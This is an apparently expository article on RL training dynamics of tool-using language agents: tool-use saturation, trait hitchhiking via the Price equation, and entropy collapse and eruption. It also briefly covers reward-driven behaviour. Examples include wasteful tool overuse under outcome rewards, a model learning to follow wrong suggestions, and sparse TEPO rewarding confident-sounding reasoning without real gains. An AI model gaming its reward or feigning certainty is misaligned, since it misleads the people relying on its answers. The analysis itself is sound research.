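Tool use does saturate if the agent never succeeds without a tool. Every correct rollout then uses one, so $A_0$ equals $I_0C_0$ and the limit is 100%. This happens, for example, when an agent needs today's share prices, which it cannot know without a search.

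A lasting bonus for correct tool use also leads to saturation, even if text answers are just as good. Suppose a correct text answer earns 1 and a correct answer with a tool earns $1+b$. The ratio of the probability of correct tool rollouts to that of correct text rollouts then grows as $e^{bt}$, without limit. It keeps growing even after both branches always give correct answers.

But the process can be slow. In the example above, with a bonus of 0.1, the tool-use rate takes about 43 units of training time to reach 99%. Without the bonus, accuracy reaches 99% after about 4 units. A run that stops soon after accuracy levels off might therefore show little of the bonus's eventual effect. In practice, a bonus led to near-constant calling in Kim and colleagues' experiment, but only slightly more calls in Dong and colleagues' experiment.

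A lasting penalty on each call has the opposite effect. A correct rollout that calls tools earns less than a correct answer without them, so the tool-use rate tends to zero if the model can succeed without tools. If answers without tools are never correct, the correct rollouts with the fewest calls become dominant, as long as they still earn more than wrong answers.

The rate of tool use approaches 0% or 100% if the success rates with and without tools stay different. Suppose they remain at 70% with tools and 50% without, perhaps because the agent learns when to call tools much faster than it learns to solve problems. The odds of using a tool then grow as $e^{0.2t}$, and the rate rises from 50% to 99% in about 23 units of time.

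### When is a call worth its cost?

Zeng and colleagues approach the question from the standpoint of the best choice rather than the course of training. They define the value of a rollout as the reward for a correct answer minus a weighted cost, which might count time, tokens or tool calls. Let $\rho$ be the reward for a correct answer, $K$ the cost of a rollout and $\lambda$ the weight on that cost. Calling a tool is then the better choice only if

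$$C - D > \frac{\lambda}{\rho}\,(K_{\text{tool}} - K_{\text{text}})$$

An outcome reward does not penalize tool calls ($\lambda = 0$), so any gain in success justifies a call. Zeng and colleagues give the example of a gain of 0.0001 and describe the resulting overuse as rational under this reward.

But training may not reach the best choice. In the idealised equation, a gain of 0.0001 hardly changes the tool-use rate, because the text branch becomes just as reliable before such a small advantage has much effect. The condition is therefore a better explanation of why an outcome reward allows wasteful calls than of why calls would become near-constant.

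A penalty on tool calls can be mild enough that a small gain in accuracy outweighs it. In the penalty experiment, a right answer receives +1 minus 0.05 per call, and a wrong answer receives −1. Making $k$ calls therefore raises the expected reward if it increases the success rate by more than $0.025kC$, where $C$ is the success rate with those calls. For one call and a success rate of 90%, the gain needs to exceed only 2.25 percentage points.

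Calls fell most on easy problems, as this condition would suggest. The 7-billion-parameter agent cut its calls by 86% on grade-school problems, but by only about half on AIME 2024. On hard problems, many calls probably still raised the chance of success enough to outweigh the penalty. If the agent later learned to solve those problems without tools, the gain from these calls would shrink and no longer outweigh the penalty.

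### Three agents with different starting habits

To see how an agent's starting habits affect later tool use, Hu and colleagues built three sets of example rollouts for Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, the vision-language model with an image-zoom tool and a Python interpreter. Each set contained 2,000 rollouts: 750 that used the zoom tool, 750 that used Python, and 500 that used neither and were the same in all three sets. The tool-using rollouts contained one call each in the Low set, two or three in the Medium set, and four or more in the High set. All three sets had roughly the same total amount of text.

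After imitating one of these sets, each agent was trained for 32 GRPO updates. Each update used 512 questions with five rollouts per question, and the reward depended only on the final answer. The researchers then tested the agents on 6,431 questions about charts, mathematics and details in images, first with tools available and then in a tool-off test, where the agents had to answer directly. The table shows the results before and after reinforcement learning.

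| Example rollouts | Accuracy with tools available | Accuracy in the tool-off test | Tool-use rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (one call) | 59.3% → 67.7% | 59.7% → 67.7% | 67.7% → 75.0% |
| Medium (two or three calls) | 47.4% → 67.7% | 62.1% → 70.6% | 58.5% → 20.8% |
| High (four or more calls) | 43.5% → 66.2% | 63.5% → 68.9% | 50.6% → 5.4% |

The three agents finished with similar accuracy but used tools at very different rates. This may be because tools affected their initial accuracy differently. The Low agent initially did about equally well with and without tools, so it had little to gain by avoiding them. The High agent initially scored 20 points lower with tools available than without. On V*Bench, a test of finding small details in images, it scored 26.7% with tools and 79.6% without.

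Much of the High agent's improvement therefore came from giving up harmful calls. Its accuracy rose by 23 points with tools available but by only 5 in the tool-off test. A training curve showing only the 23-point gain would make it look as though the agent had learned to use its tools well.

Even after training, the Medium and High agents scored almost 3 points lower when they had access to tools. Hu and colleagues interpret this as poor judgement about when to call them. That can only be part of the explanation for the High agent, which called a tool on 5.4% of questions. To account for the whole loss, tool calls would have had to turn a right answer into a wrong one on about half of those questions. The prompt also described the tools only when they were available, which may have affected answers even when the agents didn't call a tool.

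### Does reasoning before each call matter?

The sets also differed in the amount of reasoning before each call. The average was 623 tokens in Low, 302 in Medium and 161 in High, because the rollouts had similar total lengths however many calls they contained. Hu and colleagues suspected that the shorter reasoning made the High agent's calls less well planned.

The surviving calls gave some support to this idea. During reinforcement learning, the High agent's average reasoning before its first call grew from 266 to 385 tokens, and the Medium agent's from 306 to 391. However, the averages could also have risen because the agents kept using tools mainly on questions that needed more thought.

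For a more direct test, the researchers returned to the High set and kept only the rollouts with the most reasoning per call. LF25 kept 320 rollouts, with about a quarter of the original text, and LF50 kept 720, with about half. Agents trained on these smaller sets saw each example several times, to keep the total amount of training text about the same, and then went through the same reinforcement learning. The table compares them with several controls.

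| Example rollouts taken from the High set | Accuracy with tools after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| All 2,000 | 66.24% |
| LF50 | 67.92% |
| LF25 | 69.75% |
| Random quarter | 66.67% |
| Random quarter, matched to LF25 on source, tool, number of calls and length | 68.39% |
| Quarter with the most reasoning in total | 65.15% |
| LF50 with about half the reasoning before each call deleted | 65.85% |

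The random quarter did much worse than LF25, so repeating a smaller set does not explain the gain. Selecting for total reasoning did not work either, probably because a rollout can reach a high total by making many calls with a little reasoning before each.

The matched random quarter closed more than half of the gap between the random quarter and LF25, which suggests that LF25 benefited partly from the kinds of examples it contained. LF25's remaining lead of 1.36 points is weak evidence for an effect of reasoning length, because each control appears to be a single run, and accuracy varied with a standard deviation of 1.08 points across three runs of the full High set.

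Deleting reasoning from the same examples is a more direct comparison, and it lowered accuracy by about 2 points. But the shortened examples may have been harder to follow, and keeping the amount of reasoning equal meant that the agent saw the rest of each example twice as often.

LF25's advantage over the full High set is better established. LF25 averaged 69.58% across three runs, compared with 67.47% for the full set, and scored higher in each run. It also scored 1.68 points higher when Hu and colleagues repeated the comparison with another model, Qwen3.5-4B.

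Yet LF25's tool-use rate in training still fell from 57% to 6% over the 32 updates, almost as steeply as the full High agent's fall from 62% to 8%. LF25's remaining calls seem to have been better than the High agent's. In sampled rollouts judged by the language model GPT-6.1-Sol, the LF25 agent used the results of successful Python calls correctly 71% of the time on one mathematics test and 84% on another, compared with 42% and 59% for the High agent.

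Access to tools raised the LF25 agent's accuracy by 1.18 points but lowered the High agent's by 2.66. Tool calls again cannot explain all of these changes, because access to tools raised the LF25 agent's score on chart questions by 1.0 point even though it called a tool on only 0.6% of them.

### Does the equation predict the size of the changes?

The scores from the three original agents allow a rough test of the equation. The tool-off score can approximate the initial success rate of text answers when tools were available. The initial success rate of rollouts with tools can then be calculated from the overall accuracy and the tool-use rate. This estimated rate was 59% for the Low agent, 37% for the Medium agent and 24% for the High agent.

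The table compares the two resulting predictions with the observed rates. One is for training that stops when the model's accuracy reaches the observed level, and the other is for training that continues indefinitely.

| Agent | Tool-use rate at the start | Predicted rate at the observed accuracy | Predicted final limit | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 67.7% | 68% | 68% | 75.0% |
| Medium | 58.5% | 54% | 46% | 20.8% |
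| High | 50.6% | 41% | 28% | 5.4% |

The equation puts the agents in the right order and correctly predicts a fall for Medium and High. But the observed falls were several times larger than predicted, and both rates ended far below even the final limits. For the Low agent, the equation predicts almost no change, but the rate rose by 7 points.

The estimate of text accuracy could be too low, since agents may choose to answer easier questions directly. But only a large error would make the High agent's limit equal 5.4%. At the start, its text answers would have had to be right 83% of the time, compared with 64% in the tool-off test, and its rollouts with tools only 5% of the time.

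### What the equation leaves out

The most likely reason for the mismatch is that a model uses the same weights for every question. The equation treats each question separately and describes how the probabilities of its rollouts change over many steps. In the experiment, the agents trained on 16,384 questions, 512 per update, so they saw each question only once in 32 updates. The test questions did not appear in training. Whatever the agents learned must therefore have carried over from some questions to others.

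Tool use can change much faster than accuracy because some learned changes carry over between questions more easily than others. If calls usually fail, hundreds of questions in a batch all push the model towards the same simple change, which is to stop calling tools. Learning to read a particular kind of chart is harder, and fewer questions contribute to it.

By a rough calculation, the High agent's tool-use rate would have taken about 7 units of training time to fall to 5.4% if its success rates had stayed at 24% with tools and 64% without. The observed gain in accuracy corresponds to about 1 unit, which suggests that the choice of whether to use tools changed faster than accuracy did. When this happens, the gap between the branches persists while that choice is changing, and the tool-use rate moves toward an extreme instead of the limit $I_0C_0/A_0$.

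The tool-use rate averaged over many questions can also change in ways that the equation rules out for a single question. In the idealised model, the branch that starts with the higher success rate on a question keeps the higher rate, so tool use on that question can only rise or only fall. But when Hu and colleagues extended training to 64 updates, the LF25 agent's tool-use rate fell from 58.5% to 2.9% by update 16 and then recovered to 19.1%. The agent in *Agent RL Scaling Law* likewise used code less at first and then much more. A mixture of questions could produce this fall and rise if tool use drops quickly on some questions and grows slowly on others. It could also happen if an agent gets better at using its tools after it has dropped its worst calls.

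The full High agent did not recover in the longer run. Its rate fell from 59.8% to 12.3% in the first eight updates and to 0.12% by the end. At that rate, only about three of the 2,560 rollouts in an update contain a tool call, so whether the agent gets another chance to learn from its tools depends largely on luck. The equation leaves out this problem because it treats training as an average over all possible rollouts, weighted by probability. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes a related effect of the starting policy as "rich-get-richer dynamics".

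GRPO also limits how far an update can move a token's probability (clipping) and may include a penalty for moving away from an earlier version of the model. Neither seems likely to explain the mismatch, because both generally slow change, but the observed changes were larger than predicted.

The effect of rollout length is harder to judge. Some versions of GRPO divide the training signal for a rollout by its number of tokens, so the marker that opens a call in a long rollout receives a smaller update than the first token of a short text answer. This weakens both the reinforcement of successful calls and the discouragement of failed ones. Long rollouts are also more likely to hit a length limit and fail, which lowers $C$ even if the calls were useful.

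### Can tool use spread without helping?

The change in tool use depends on how often rollouts with tools succeed, not on whether the tools caused the success. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, study this distinction using the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology for how natural selection changes a population's average trait from one generation to the next. For a language model, a trait can be any measurable property of its output, such as whether a rollout contains a tool call.

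Let $s$ be the score of a rollout on some trait, and let $\omega$ be the rollout's probability after an update divided by its probability before. The average level of the trait, $T$, then changes by

$$\Delta T = \text{Cov}(\omega, s) + \mathbb{E}[\omega\,\Delta s]$$

The first term, which Soubki and colleagues call selection, is the covariance between the two. It is positive if the update tends to favour rollouts with the trait. The second term, transmission, covers changes in the score of a given rollout, which can happen if the score depends on the model's internal activity. Transmission is zero for tool use, because whether a given rollout contains a call doesn't depend on which version of the model wrote it.

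If $s$ is 1 for rollouts with a tool call and 0 for the rest, $T$ is the tool-use rate. If the update favours rollouts only in proportion to their reward, the covariance is proportional to $I(1-I)(C-D)$, so Hu and colleagues' equation is a special case of the Price equation. The general form still holds when weights are shared or updates are clipped, because $\omega$ measures the update's actual effect. But calculating $\omega$ requires the updated model, so the equation can explain a change afterwards but can't predict it without further assumptions.

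A trait can spread in this way without helping. For example, suppose half of an agent's rollouts contain careful reasoning and succeed 80% of the time, while the rest are careless and succeed 40% of the time. Careful rollouts call a calculator 80% of the time and careless ones 20%, but the calculator never changes the answer. Rollouts with a call then succeed 72% of the time and those without 48%, so in the idealised model the tool-use rate rises from 50% to 60%. Soubki and colleagues call this trait hitchhiking.

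They first tested the account on a small artificial policy with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions per prompt, for which they could calculate every probability exactly. The reward depended on an action's quality, and they varied the correlation between that quality and an unrewarded trait. The trait spread when the correlation was positive and declined when it was negative, as the equation predicts.

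They then trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included a suggested answer. The share of correct suggestions ranged from 10% to 90% across runs. The reward depended only on whether the model's own answer was correct. Estimates from the Price equation closely matched the measured change in how readily the model followed wrong suggestions.

Models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong suggestion in the test. Following such suggestions during training beats guessing among four options, but the result shows how a habit that helps on average can spread to cases where it does harm. The same could happen with tools if an agent learns to call them on hard problems and carries the habit over to easy ones. Zeng and colleagues found that calls on grade-school problems rose during training for one model and fell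 for a larger one.

### Forecasting which habits will spread

Equations of this kind can still help forecast behaviour if researchers first measure how quickly a particular training set-up changes it. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) predicted changes in alignment-relevant behaviours using both how common a behaviour was after supervised fine-tuning (the stage in which a model imitates examples) and the average advantage of rollouts that showed it. These predictions were more accurate than those based on the starting frequency alone.

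The forecasts used a single constant for the speed of learning, fitted to one run, and the report compares predicted with actual gains in reward across 318 runs. In the forecasts, reward rises in proportion to the spread of rewards within each group of rollouts, then levels off once the agent reliably solves the problems it used to solve only some of the time. Tool use might need its own constant, because it changed much faster than accuracy in the High agent.

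*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. These measurements would let researchers test explanations of such changes that currently rest mostly on qualitative argument.

The diversity of training tasks may affect how often a model calls tools. In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, reasoning aimed at obtaining reward can come to dominate even if it is very rare at first, provided the training tasks are diverse enough. If the same holds for tools, training on many tasks that need them would favour a general habit of calling tools over judging each time whether a call is useful.

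## Why does entropy fall as an agent learns to use tools?

Entropy usually falls during reinforcement learning because the actions a model is already likely to take also tend to earn the most reward, so each update makes them even more likely. Some of this fall is harmless because the model is learning to write calls that the software can run, but some of it can remove alternatives that would have worked. In tasks with many steps, entropy can rise again later in training, and the model's output often gets worse when it does.

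### Rewarding what is already likely

Suppose a policy chooses option $j$ with probability $p_j$. As training time $t$ passes, its entropy $H = -\sum_j p_j \ln p_j$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{dH}{dt} = -\sum_j \frac{dp_j}{dt}\,(\ln p_j + 1)$$

The probabilities always add up to one, so their changes add up to zero and the 1 in the bracket has no effect. Writing each change as $p_j$ times the change in $\ln p_j$ gives

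$$\frac{dH}{dt} = -\sum_j p_j \ln p_j\,\frac{d \ln p_j}{dt} = -\text{Cov}\!\left(\ln p,\ \frac{d \ln p}{dt}\right)$$

Li, Im and Li (2026) derive in *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* that entropy falls when the covariance is positive, meaning that the options whose probabilities grow fastest relative to their current values are mostly the ones that were already likely.

Reward determines which options gain. In the idealised model behind the equation for the tool-use rate, the log-probability of a rollout grows at a rate equal to its advantage, here its reward minus the average reward. The result is then

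$$\frac{dH}{dt} = -\text{Cov}(\ln p,\ \text{advantage})$$

Reinforcing a likely action lowers entropy, and reinforcing a rare one raises it. This is the central theoretical result of *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025).

The effect of an update depends on the training method. *The Role of Entropy in Visual Grounding* (2025) derives that, under the simplest policy-gradient update, the score the model gives an action before scores are converted to probabilities changes in proportion to the action's advantage multiplied by its current probability. A rare action's score therefore changes less than that of a common action with the same advantage, which makes it harder for a rare success to raise entropy.

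The formula is easy to apply to the choice between calling a tool and answering in text. With a tool-use rate $I$ and success rates $C$ with tools and $D$ without, the entropy of that choice changes at the rate

$$\frac{dH}{dt} = -I(1-I)(C-D)\,\ln\frac{I}{1-I}$$

Suppose rollouts with tools succeed 20 percentage points more often. If the agent already calls a tool 90% of the time, entropy falls at about 0.04 nats per unit of training time. If it calls a tool only 10% of the time, entropy rises at the same rate, because training reinforces the rarer option. As an agent moves from 10% to 90%, its entropy rises from 0.325 nats to a peak of 0.693 when it calls a tool half the time, then falls back to the same 0.325 nats.

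Entropy falls in most runs because a trained language model's likely answers are right more often than its unlikely ones. Cui and colleagues found that the covariance between how likely an answer was and how well it scored was high early in training, then declined but stayed mostly positive, so entropy kept falling.

The fall in entropy also reinforces itself. *ENVS* (2026), a paper on agents that operate graphical interfaces, points out that each update learns from samples drawn from a policy that the previous update has already narrowed. The paper also argues that this kind of training cannot raise the entropy of actions without an explicit entropy bonus. But its own formula allows a rise whenever rare actions do better than common ones, although in practice the agent has to sample those rare actions first, which is difficult.

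*Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) found that training only on successful samples made entropy collapse quickly, while training only on failures kept it high. A model mostly samples options it already favours, so reinforcing its successes usually concentrates probability further on those options. Discouraging its failures usually spreads probability from those options to the others.

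### Does the formula hold for real models?

The derivation with advantages assumes a separate adjustable score for every action in every situation. Language models share their weights across all situations, so an update that reinforces one action can change the probabilities of others in ways that the advantages do not predict. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the mathematics is much more complex for language models.

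In tests on language models, Cui and colleagues reported that the covariance matched the changes in entropy, but *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found only weak correlations between the two from one training step to the next. The paper suggests that the theory assumes a simpler optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes) than the one used in practice.

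In *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), a covariance formula correctly predicted whether entropy would rise or fall in 42 of 44 intervals between saved versions of a model, taken from 11 runs that did not fail. It also predicted the size of the change, with a median error of 12.7%. The formula seems to describe the general trend in stable runs well but to predict individual steps poorly. This may be because changes over a single step are small and noisy, whereas changes between saved versions add up over a longer stretch of training.

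### A fitted link between entropy and accuracy

Cui and colleagues also looked for a direct relationship between entropy and test performance. They trained 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and coding problems, using GRPO and similar methods and no added measures to keep entropy up. Accuracy $R$ closely followed the curve

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to each model and training set. As entropy approaches zero, accuracy approaches a ceiling of $b - a$. The researchers described this as a trade of entropy for reward, in which performance stops improving once the entropy runs out.

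On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in performance came in the first 200 of 2,400 training steps. By step 800, both figures were above 90%.

Later work suggests that the curve, an important early result, describes a common pattern in certain runs rather than a general law. *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* (2025) derives an approximate version of the same equation, but only when the learning rate follows a particular exponential schedule and the target policy always earns full reward.

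Accuracy can also change while entropy stays about the same. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports training a model with about 1 billion parameters on grade-school mathematics with GRPO. Its entropy fell from 0.72 to about 0.11 in the first 120 steps and then stayed between 0.10 and 0.12 for the remaining 80. One run reached its best accuracy at the end of this period, while another peaked at step 150 and then lost 3.3 points. The fitted curve would predict almost no change in accuracy over these 80 steps, because entropy was nearly constant.

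In other runs, entropy and performance fell together. *SWE-Ladder* (2026) trained a coding agent with GRPO for 70 iterations. Between the first ten iterations and the last ten, average entropy fell from 0.0300 to 0.0061 and average training reward fell from 0.236 to 0.055, while the amount of text the agent wrote doubled. Other methods in the paper kept entropy higher, but higher entropy alone did not explain how well they did on held-out tasks.

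*SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) found a similar joint fall in entropy and success rates in a Qwen model that had been trained on its example solutions nearly six times before reinforcement learning. Between steps 50 and 200, its entropy fell from 0.013 to 0.005 nats. Its success rate on single attempts fell from 8.5% to 2.0%, and its chance of solving a problem at least once in ten attempts (pass@10) fell from 52.7% to 17.6%.

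The paper attributes the decline to a loop in which low entropy leaves the agent without a learning signal. At a success rate of 2%, all eight rollouts in a group fail about 85% of the time, and GRPO then has no differences in reward to learn from. But the loop was escapable, because pass@10 recovered to 33.1% by step 400.

It is also unclear whether entropy itself drives performance. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) cites work in which training a model directly to lower its entropy improved its results. For agents that reason with tools, however, *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* found that the better-performing training recipes had higher entropy, while a weaker recipe's entropy collapsed early. Too much entropy also made training unstable. These results do not directly contradict the fitted curve, because they compare runs with different recipes, while the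 curve follows a single run over time.

### Which tokens lose entropy?

An agent's output mixes free-form reasoning with tool calls that must follow a strict format. Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, measured the entropy of each part separately. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO on about 2,300 single-turn tool-calling tasks.

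Reasoning entropy rose slightly at first and then fell. Tool-call entropy spiked briefly and then settled. It stayed well below reasoning entropy. Liu and colleagues interpret the spike as a short period of exploring different calls and attribute the low entropy to the calls' constrained structure.

However, an agent's calls can vary even when its average entropy per token is low. Brackets, field names and other fixed parts of a call have almost no entropy once the model knows the format. Suppose a call contains 36 such tokens and four search-term tokens with an entropy of 1 nat each. The average over the call is about 0.1 nats per token, even though the agent may be trying many different searches.

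The curves also leave out the choice between a tool and text, because the tokens inside a call come after that choice. The agent's reasoning may already have settled it. If so, the agent's actions vary only as much as its reasoning does, and training that makes the reasoning more uniform can make the actions more uniform too, even if entropy at the moment of choice falls no further. To measure how much an agent's actions vary, a researcher should have it reason afresh before each action instead of sampling many actions after one fixed passage of reasoning.

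Tokens also contribute unequally to the pressure on entropy. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* grouped tokens by whether they followed a successful or failed beginning of a response, then measured how much of the positive covariance came from the top 1% of contributing tokens in each group. Their share was 4.6% to 18.2% in the successful group and 70.4% to 99.3% in the failed group. For one training method, though, so many tokens tied at the cutoff that the nominal top 1% included more than half of the tokens.

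Entropy can also change more slowly because many tasks stop providing a learning signal. In the runs by Liu and colleagues, only about 20% of tasks had a mix of better and worse rollouts. Once every rollout for a task was correct, they were usually all correct the next time the task came up. Such tasks no longer raise or lower entropy, which may help explain why tool-call entropy levelled off.

### Entropy can rise again in multi-step tasks

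Li, Im and Li found a different pattern in agents that take many steps to finish a task. Entropy fell at first, then rose sharply and fell again, sometimes several times in one run. They call this cyclical entropy eruption.

The experiments used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion, trained with GRPO and GiGPO, a related method for agents. The agents worked on household tasks in a text-based simulation (AlfWorld), shopping on a simulated website (WebShop) and questions that required a search engine. In AlfWorld and WebShop, success earned 10 points and failure earned 0, with a penalty of 0.1 for invalid actions.

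**Entropy descent.** In the first phase, entropy fell while the share of valid actions rose quickly and levelled off. Li, Im and Li explain this by treating the probability of success as the product of the probabilities of a valid format and a correct solution. Suppose an agent's solution is correct 80% of the time, but its format is valid only 20% of the time, and the two are independent. It succeeds in 16% of attempts. Raising the rate of valid formatting by one percentage point adds 0.8 points to its success rate, while the same increase in the rate of correct solutions adds only 0.2.

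This explains why better formatting is more valuable at the start, but it doesn't mean formatting must improve first. How quickly the model makes each improvement also depends on how easy it is to learn. Formatting is probably easier to learn, because the same few rules apply to every task.

The Llama models could not produce valid rollouts at the start, so the researchers first trained them on example agent rollouts, a stage called mid-training. Mid-training made the first phase much shorter and in some runs almost eliminated it. The models had already learned the format, so much of the early fall in entropy had happened before reinforcement learning began.

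In the second phase, **entropy eruption**, entropy rose because valid rollouts became less likely. The researchers trace this to the similarity between successful and failed rollouts. An agent that buys the wrong shirt may make almost the same searches and clicks as one that buys the right shirt. The model's internal representations of the two attempts are then similar too, so an update that makes the failed attempt less likely can also make the successful one less likely.

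To see how this works, let $g_i$ be the gradient for rollout $i$, meaning the direction in which to change the weights to make that rollout more likely. If $A_j$ is the advantage of rollout $j$ and $\eta$ is the learning rate, the log-probability of rollout $i$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{d \ln \pi(y_i)}{dt} = \eta \sum_j A_j \langle g_i, g_j \rangle$$

The term $\langle g_i, g_j \rangle$ is large and positive when the two gradients are long and point in similar directions.

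Suppose one success has an advantage of +1 and a gradient of length 1, and one failure has an advantage of −1 and a gradient of length 2. If the gradients point in similar directions, with a cosine of 0.9, the success's log-probability gains 1 from its own reinforcement but loses 1.8 from the push against the failure, so it falls even though the success earned a reward. With a cosine of 0.2, the loss would be only 0.4, and the success would become more likely.

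These likely rollouts now lose probability to outputs that used to be unlikely, so the covariance in the formula turns negative and entropy rises.

Several measurements support this account. The average log-probability of valid and correct rollouts fell during training. For Llama 3.2 3B on WebShop, just before an eruption, failed rollouts interfered with the rest of their group more strongly than successful ones did. This difference weakened or partly reversed afterwards. The timing fits the explanation, but another cause could be behind both changes.

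During eruptions, the agents repeated sentences more often and picked product attributes that did not appear on the web page, so not all of the extra entropy was useful exploration.

In the third phase, entropy subsidence, the agents' rollouts were more varied, so their gradients interfered less with each other. Correct rollouts became more likely again and entropy fell. But as the policy settled on a narrow set of correct rollouts, its rollouts became more alike, which led to the next eruption.

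Some of the damage remained because a rollout with repeated sentences can still reach the right answer, and the reward then reinforces the repetition along with the correct actions. In the worst case, Llama 3.2 1B on WebShop, reward fell to zero after an eruption.

### Training the model to tell success from failure

Li, Im and Li tried to prevent eruptions by making successful and failed rollouts less alike inside the model. Their method, Separation-Enhanced Agent Learning (SEAL), adds a small classifier that reads the model's representation of each token and estimates the probability $q$ that the token belongs to a successful rollout. The loss for one token is

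$$-\big[z \ln q + (1-z)\ln(1-q)\big]$$

where $z$ is 1 if the rollout succeeded and 0 if it failed. Training adds the average of this loss, multiplied by a chosen weight, to the usual reinforcement learning loss. The agent does not need the classifier after training, so SEAL adds no cost when the agent is in use.

Entropy rose less sharply with SEAL, and sentence repetition became less common. The table shows success rates for agents trained with GRPO.

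| Model | AlfWorld, without → with SEAL | WebShop, without → with SEAL |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 82.6% → 89.3% | 0.0% → 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 87.2% → 94.4% | 73.0% → 81.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 91.1% → 95.7% | 63.3% → 77.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 81.0% → 83.8% | 77.0% → 80.1% |

SEAL also improved all eight corresponding results with GiGPO. On questions that required search, it raised average accuracy from 44.4% to 48.4% for Llama 3.2 3B and from 45.2% to 46.8% for Qwen2.5 7B.

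Over three GRPO runs, SEAL raised the average WebShop success rate of Llama 3.2 3B from 67.1% to 77.0%, much more than the rate varied between runs. For Qwen2.5 7B, the average gains were only 0.8 points on WebShop and 1.2 points on AlfWorld, and could be due to chance.

These results suggest that similar representations contribute to eruptions, though learning to recognise successful rollouts might also help an agent in other ways. They also show that an agent can perform better when its entropy rises less.

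### Does entropy rise or fall after a tool call?

Two studies seem to disagree about how entropy changes within a rollout when a tool returns its output, but they measured different stretches of text. *Agentic Reinforced Policy Optimization*, which introduced the method ARPO, found that entropy rises sharply, while Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of Entropy in Optimizing Tool-Use Behaviors*, found that it usually falls after a good call.

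In ARPO, entropy rose after a tool's output, and the rise lasted for about 10 to 50 tokens. The method compares entropy over the first few of these tokens with entropy over the rollout's opening tokens to decide where to sample extra continuations. The rise was larger after a search than after a Python call. The paper suggests this is because search results bring in varied text, whereas Python often returns just a number.

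Li, Wang and colleagues averaged entropy over the whole passage of reasoning after a tool call and subtracted the average for the passage before it. They used GPT-4o-mini to judge which calls were good and which were poor. In tests on mathematics, search and more demanding research questions, the entropy of a version of Qwen3-8B fine-tuned on example rollouts fell by an average of 0.025 nats after good calls and rose by an average of 0.019 after poor ones. For Llama 3.1 8B, it fell by 0.024 after good calls and rose by 0.011 after poor ones.

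Entropy can rise just after a tool call and still be lower on average across the whole passage that follows. Suppose an agent writes 200 tokens of reasoning before a call, with an average entropy of 0.30 nats. After the call, the first 50 tokens average 0.50 nats as the agent takes in the new information, and the next 150 average 0.20 as it works out the answer. The average for all 200 tokens after the call is 0.275 nats, which is 0.025 lower than before.

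The link between good calls and falling entropy also has exceptions. For Llama 3.1 8B on search questions, entropy rose very slightly even after good calls. The judge may also have made the link appear stronger, because it read the reasoning that followed each call. Confident reasoning might have made a call look more useful than it was.

Li, Wang and colleagues then used falling entropy as a reward in a method called TEPO, which has two versions. The sparse version multiplies the score for the final answer by the share of tool calls that lowered entropy. The dense version gives a correct answer extra credit for each call that lowered entropy. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B on research questions.

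| Training | Entropy change after poor calls | Entropy change after good calls | Share of calls judged good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of examples only | −0.003 | −0.025 | 14.0% |
| Sparse TEPO | −0.041 | −0.067 | 16.4% |
| Dense TEPO | −0.010 | −0.035 | 18.5% |

After training with sparse TEPO, entropy fell more following poor tool calls than it had following good ones before training. The agent had become more confident after almost any call, but the share of good calls had risen by only 2.4 percentage points. Rewarding certainty directly risks this outcome, because a model can learn to sound sure without learning anything useful from its tools.

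Sparse TEPO also encourages an agent to avoid tools. A rollout loses part of its answer score if any call fails to lower entropy, so a rollout without calls always keeps its full score. The average number of calls per research question fell from 5.65 after imitation to 1.23 after sparse TEPO and 1.77 after ordinary GRPO. Accuracy was similar, at 9.7% for sparse TEPO and 9.4% for GRPO.

### Learning the format or losing alternatives?

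The total fall in entropy does not reveal how much of it came from learning the format and how much from losing alternatives. The chain rule can separate the two. If $v$ is the probability that an action is valid, then

$$H = H(v) + v\,H_{\text{valid}} + (1-v)\,H_{\text{invalid}}$$

where $H(v)$ is the entropy of whether the action is valid, and the other two entropies measure the variety among valid and invalid actions.

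Suppose 40% of an agent's actions are valid at first. The entropy is 1 nat among the valid actions and 3 nats among the invalid ones, since there are many ways to get a format wrong. The total is about 2.87 nats. If training raises the valid share to 99% and changes nothing else, the total falls to about 1.08 nats. The agent has lost more than 60% of its entropy, but its valid actions are as varied as before.

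Now suppose the entropy among valid actions falls from 1 nat to 0.1, which lowers the total from 1.08 to about 0.19. This fall is only half as large as the first but, unlike the first, it removes usable alternatives. A steep drop at the start of training is therefore less worrying if the share of valid actions is rising at the same time, as it was in the first phase of the runs by Li, Im and Li.

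Learning the format is harmless only if the invalid actions had no value. Suppose a task allows text answers, but the training software treats any turn without a tool call as a format error. A penalty for format errors would then train the agent to stop answering without tools, and the rising share of valid actions would make this look like progress.

*ENVS* measures the variety of actions more directly. At each of 54 points in its tasks, the researchers sampled eight actions and grouped them by type and approximate screen position. Two clicks on the same button counted as the same action, even if the agent's reasoning differed. An agent trained by online reinforcement learning took less varied actions than the original model, while one trained by the paper's own search-based method took more varied actions.

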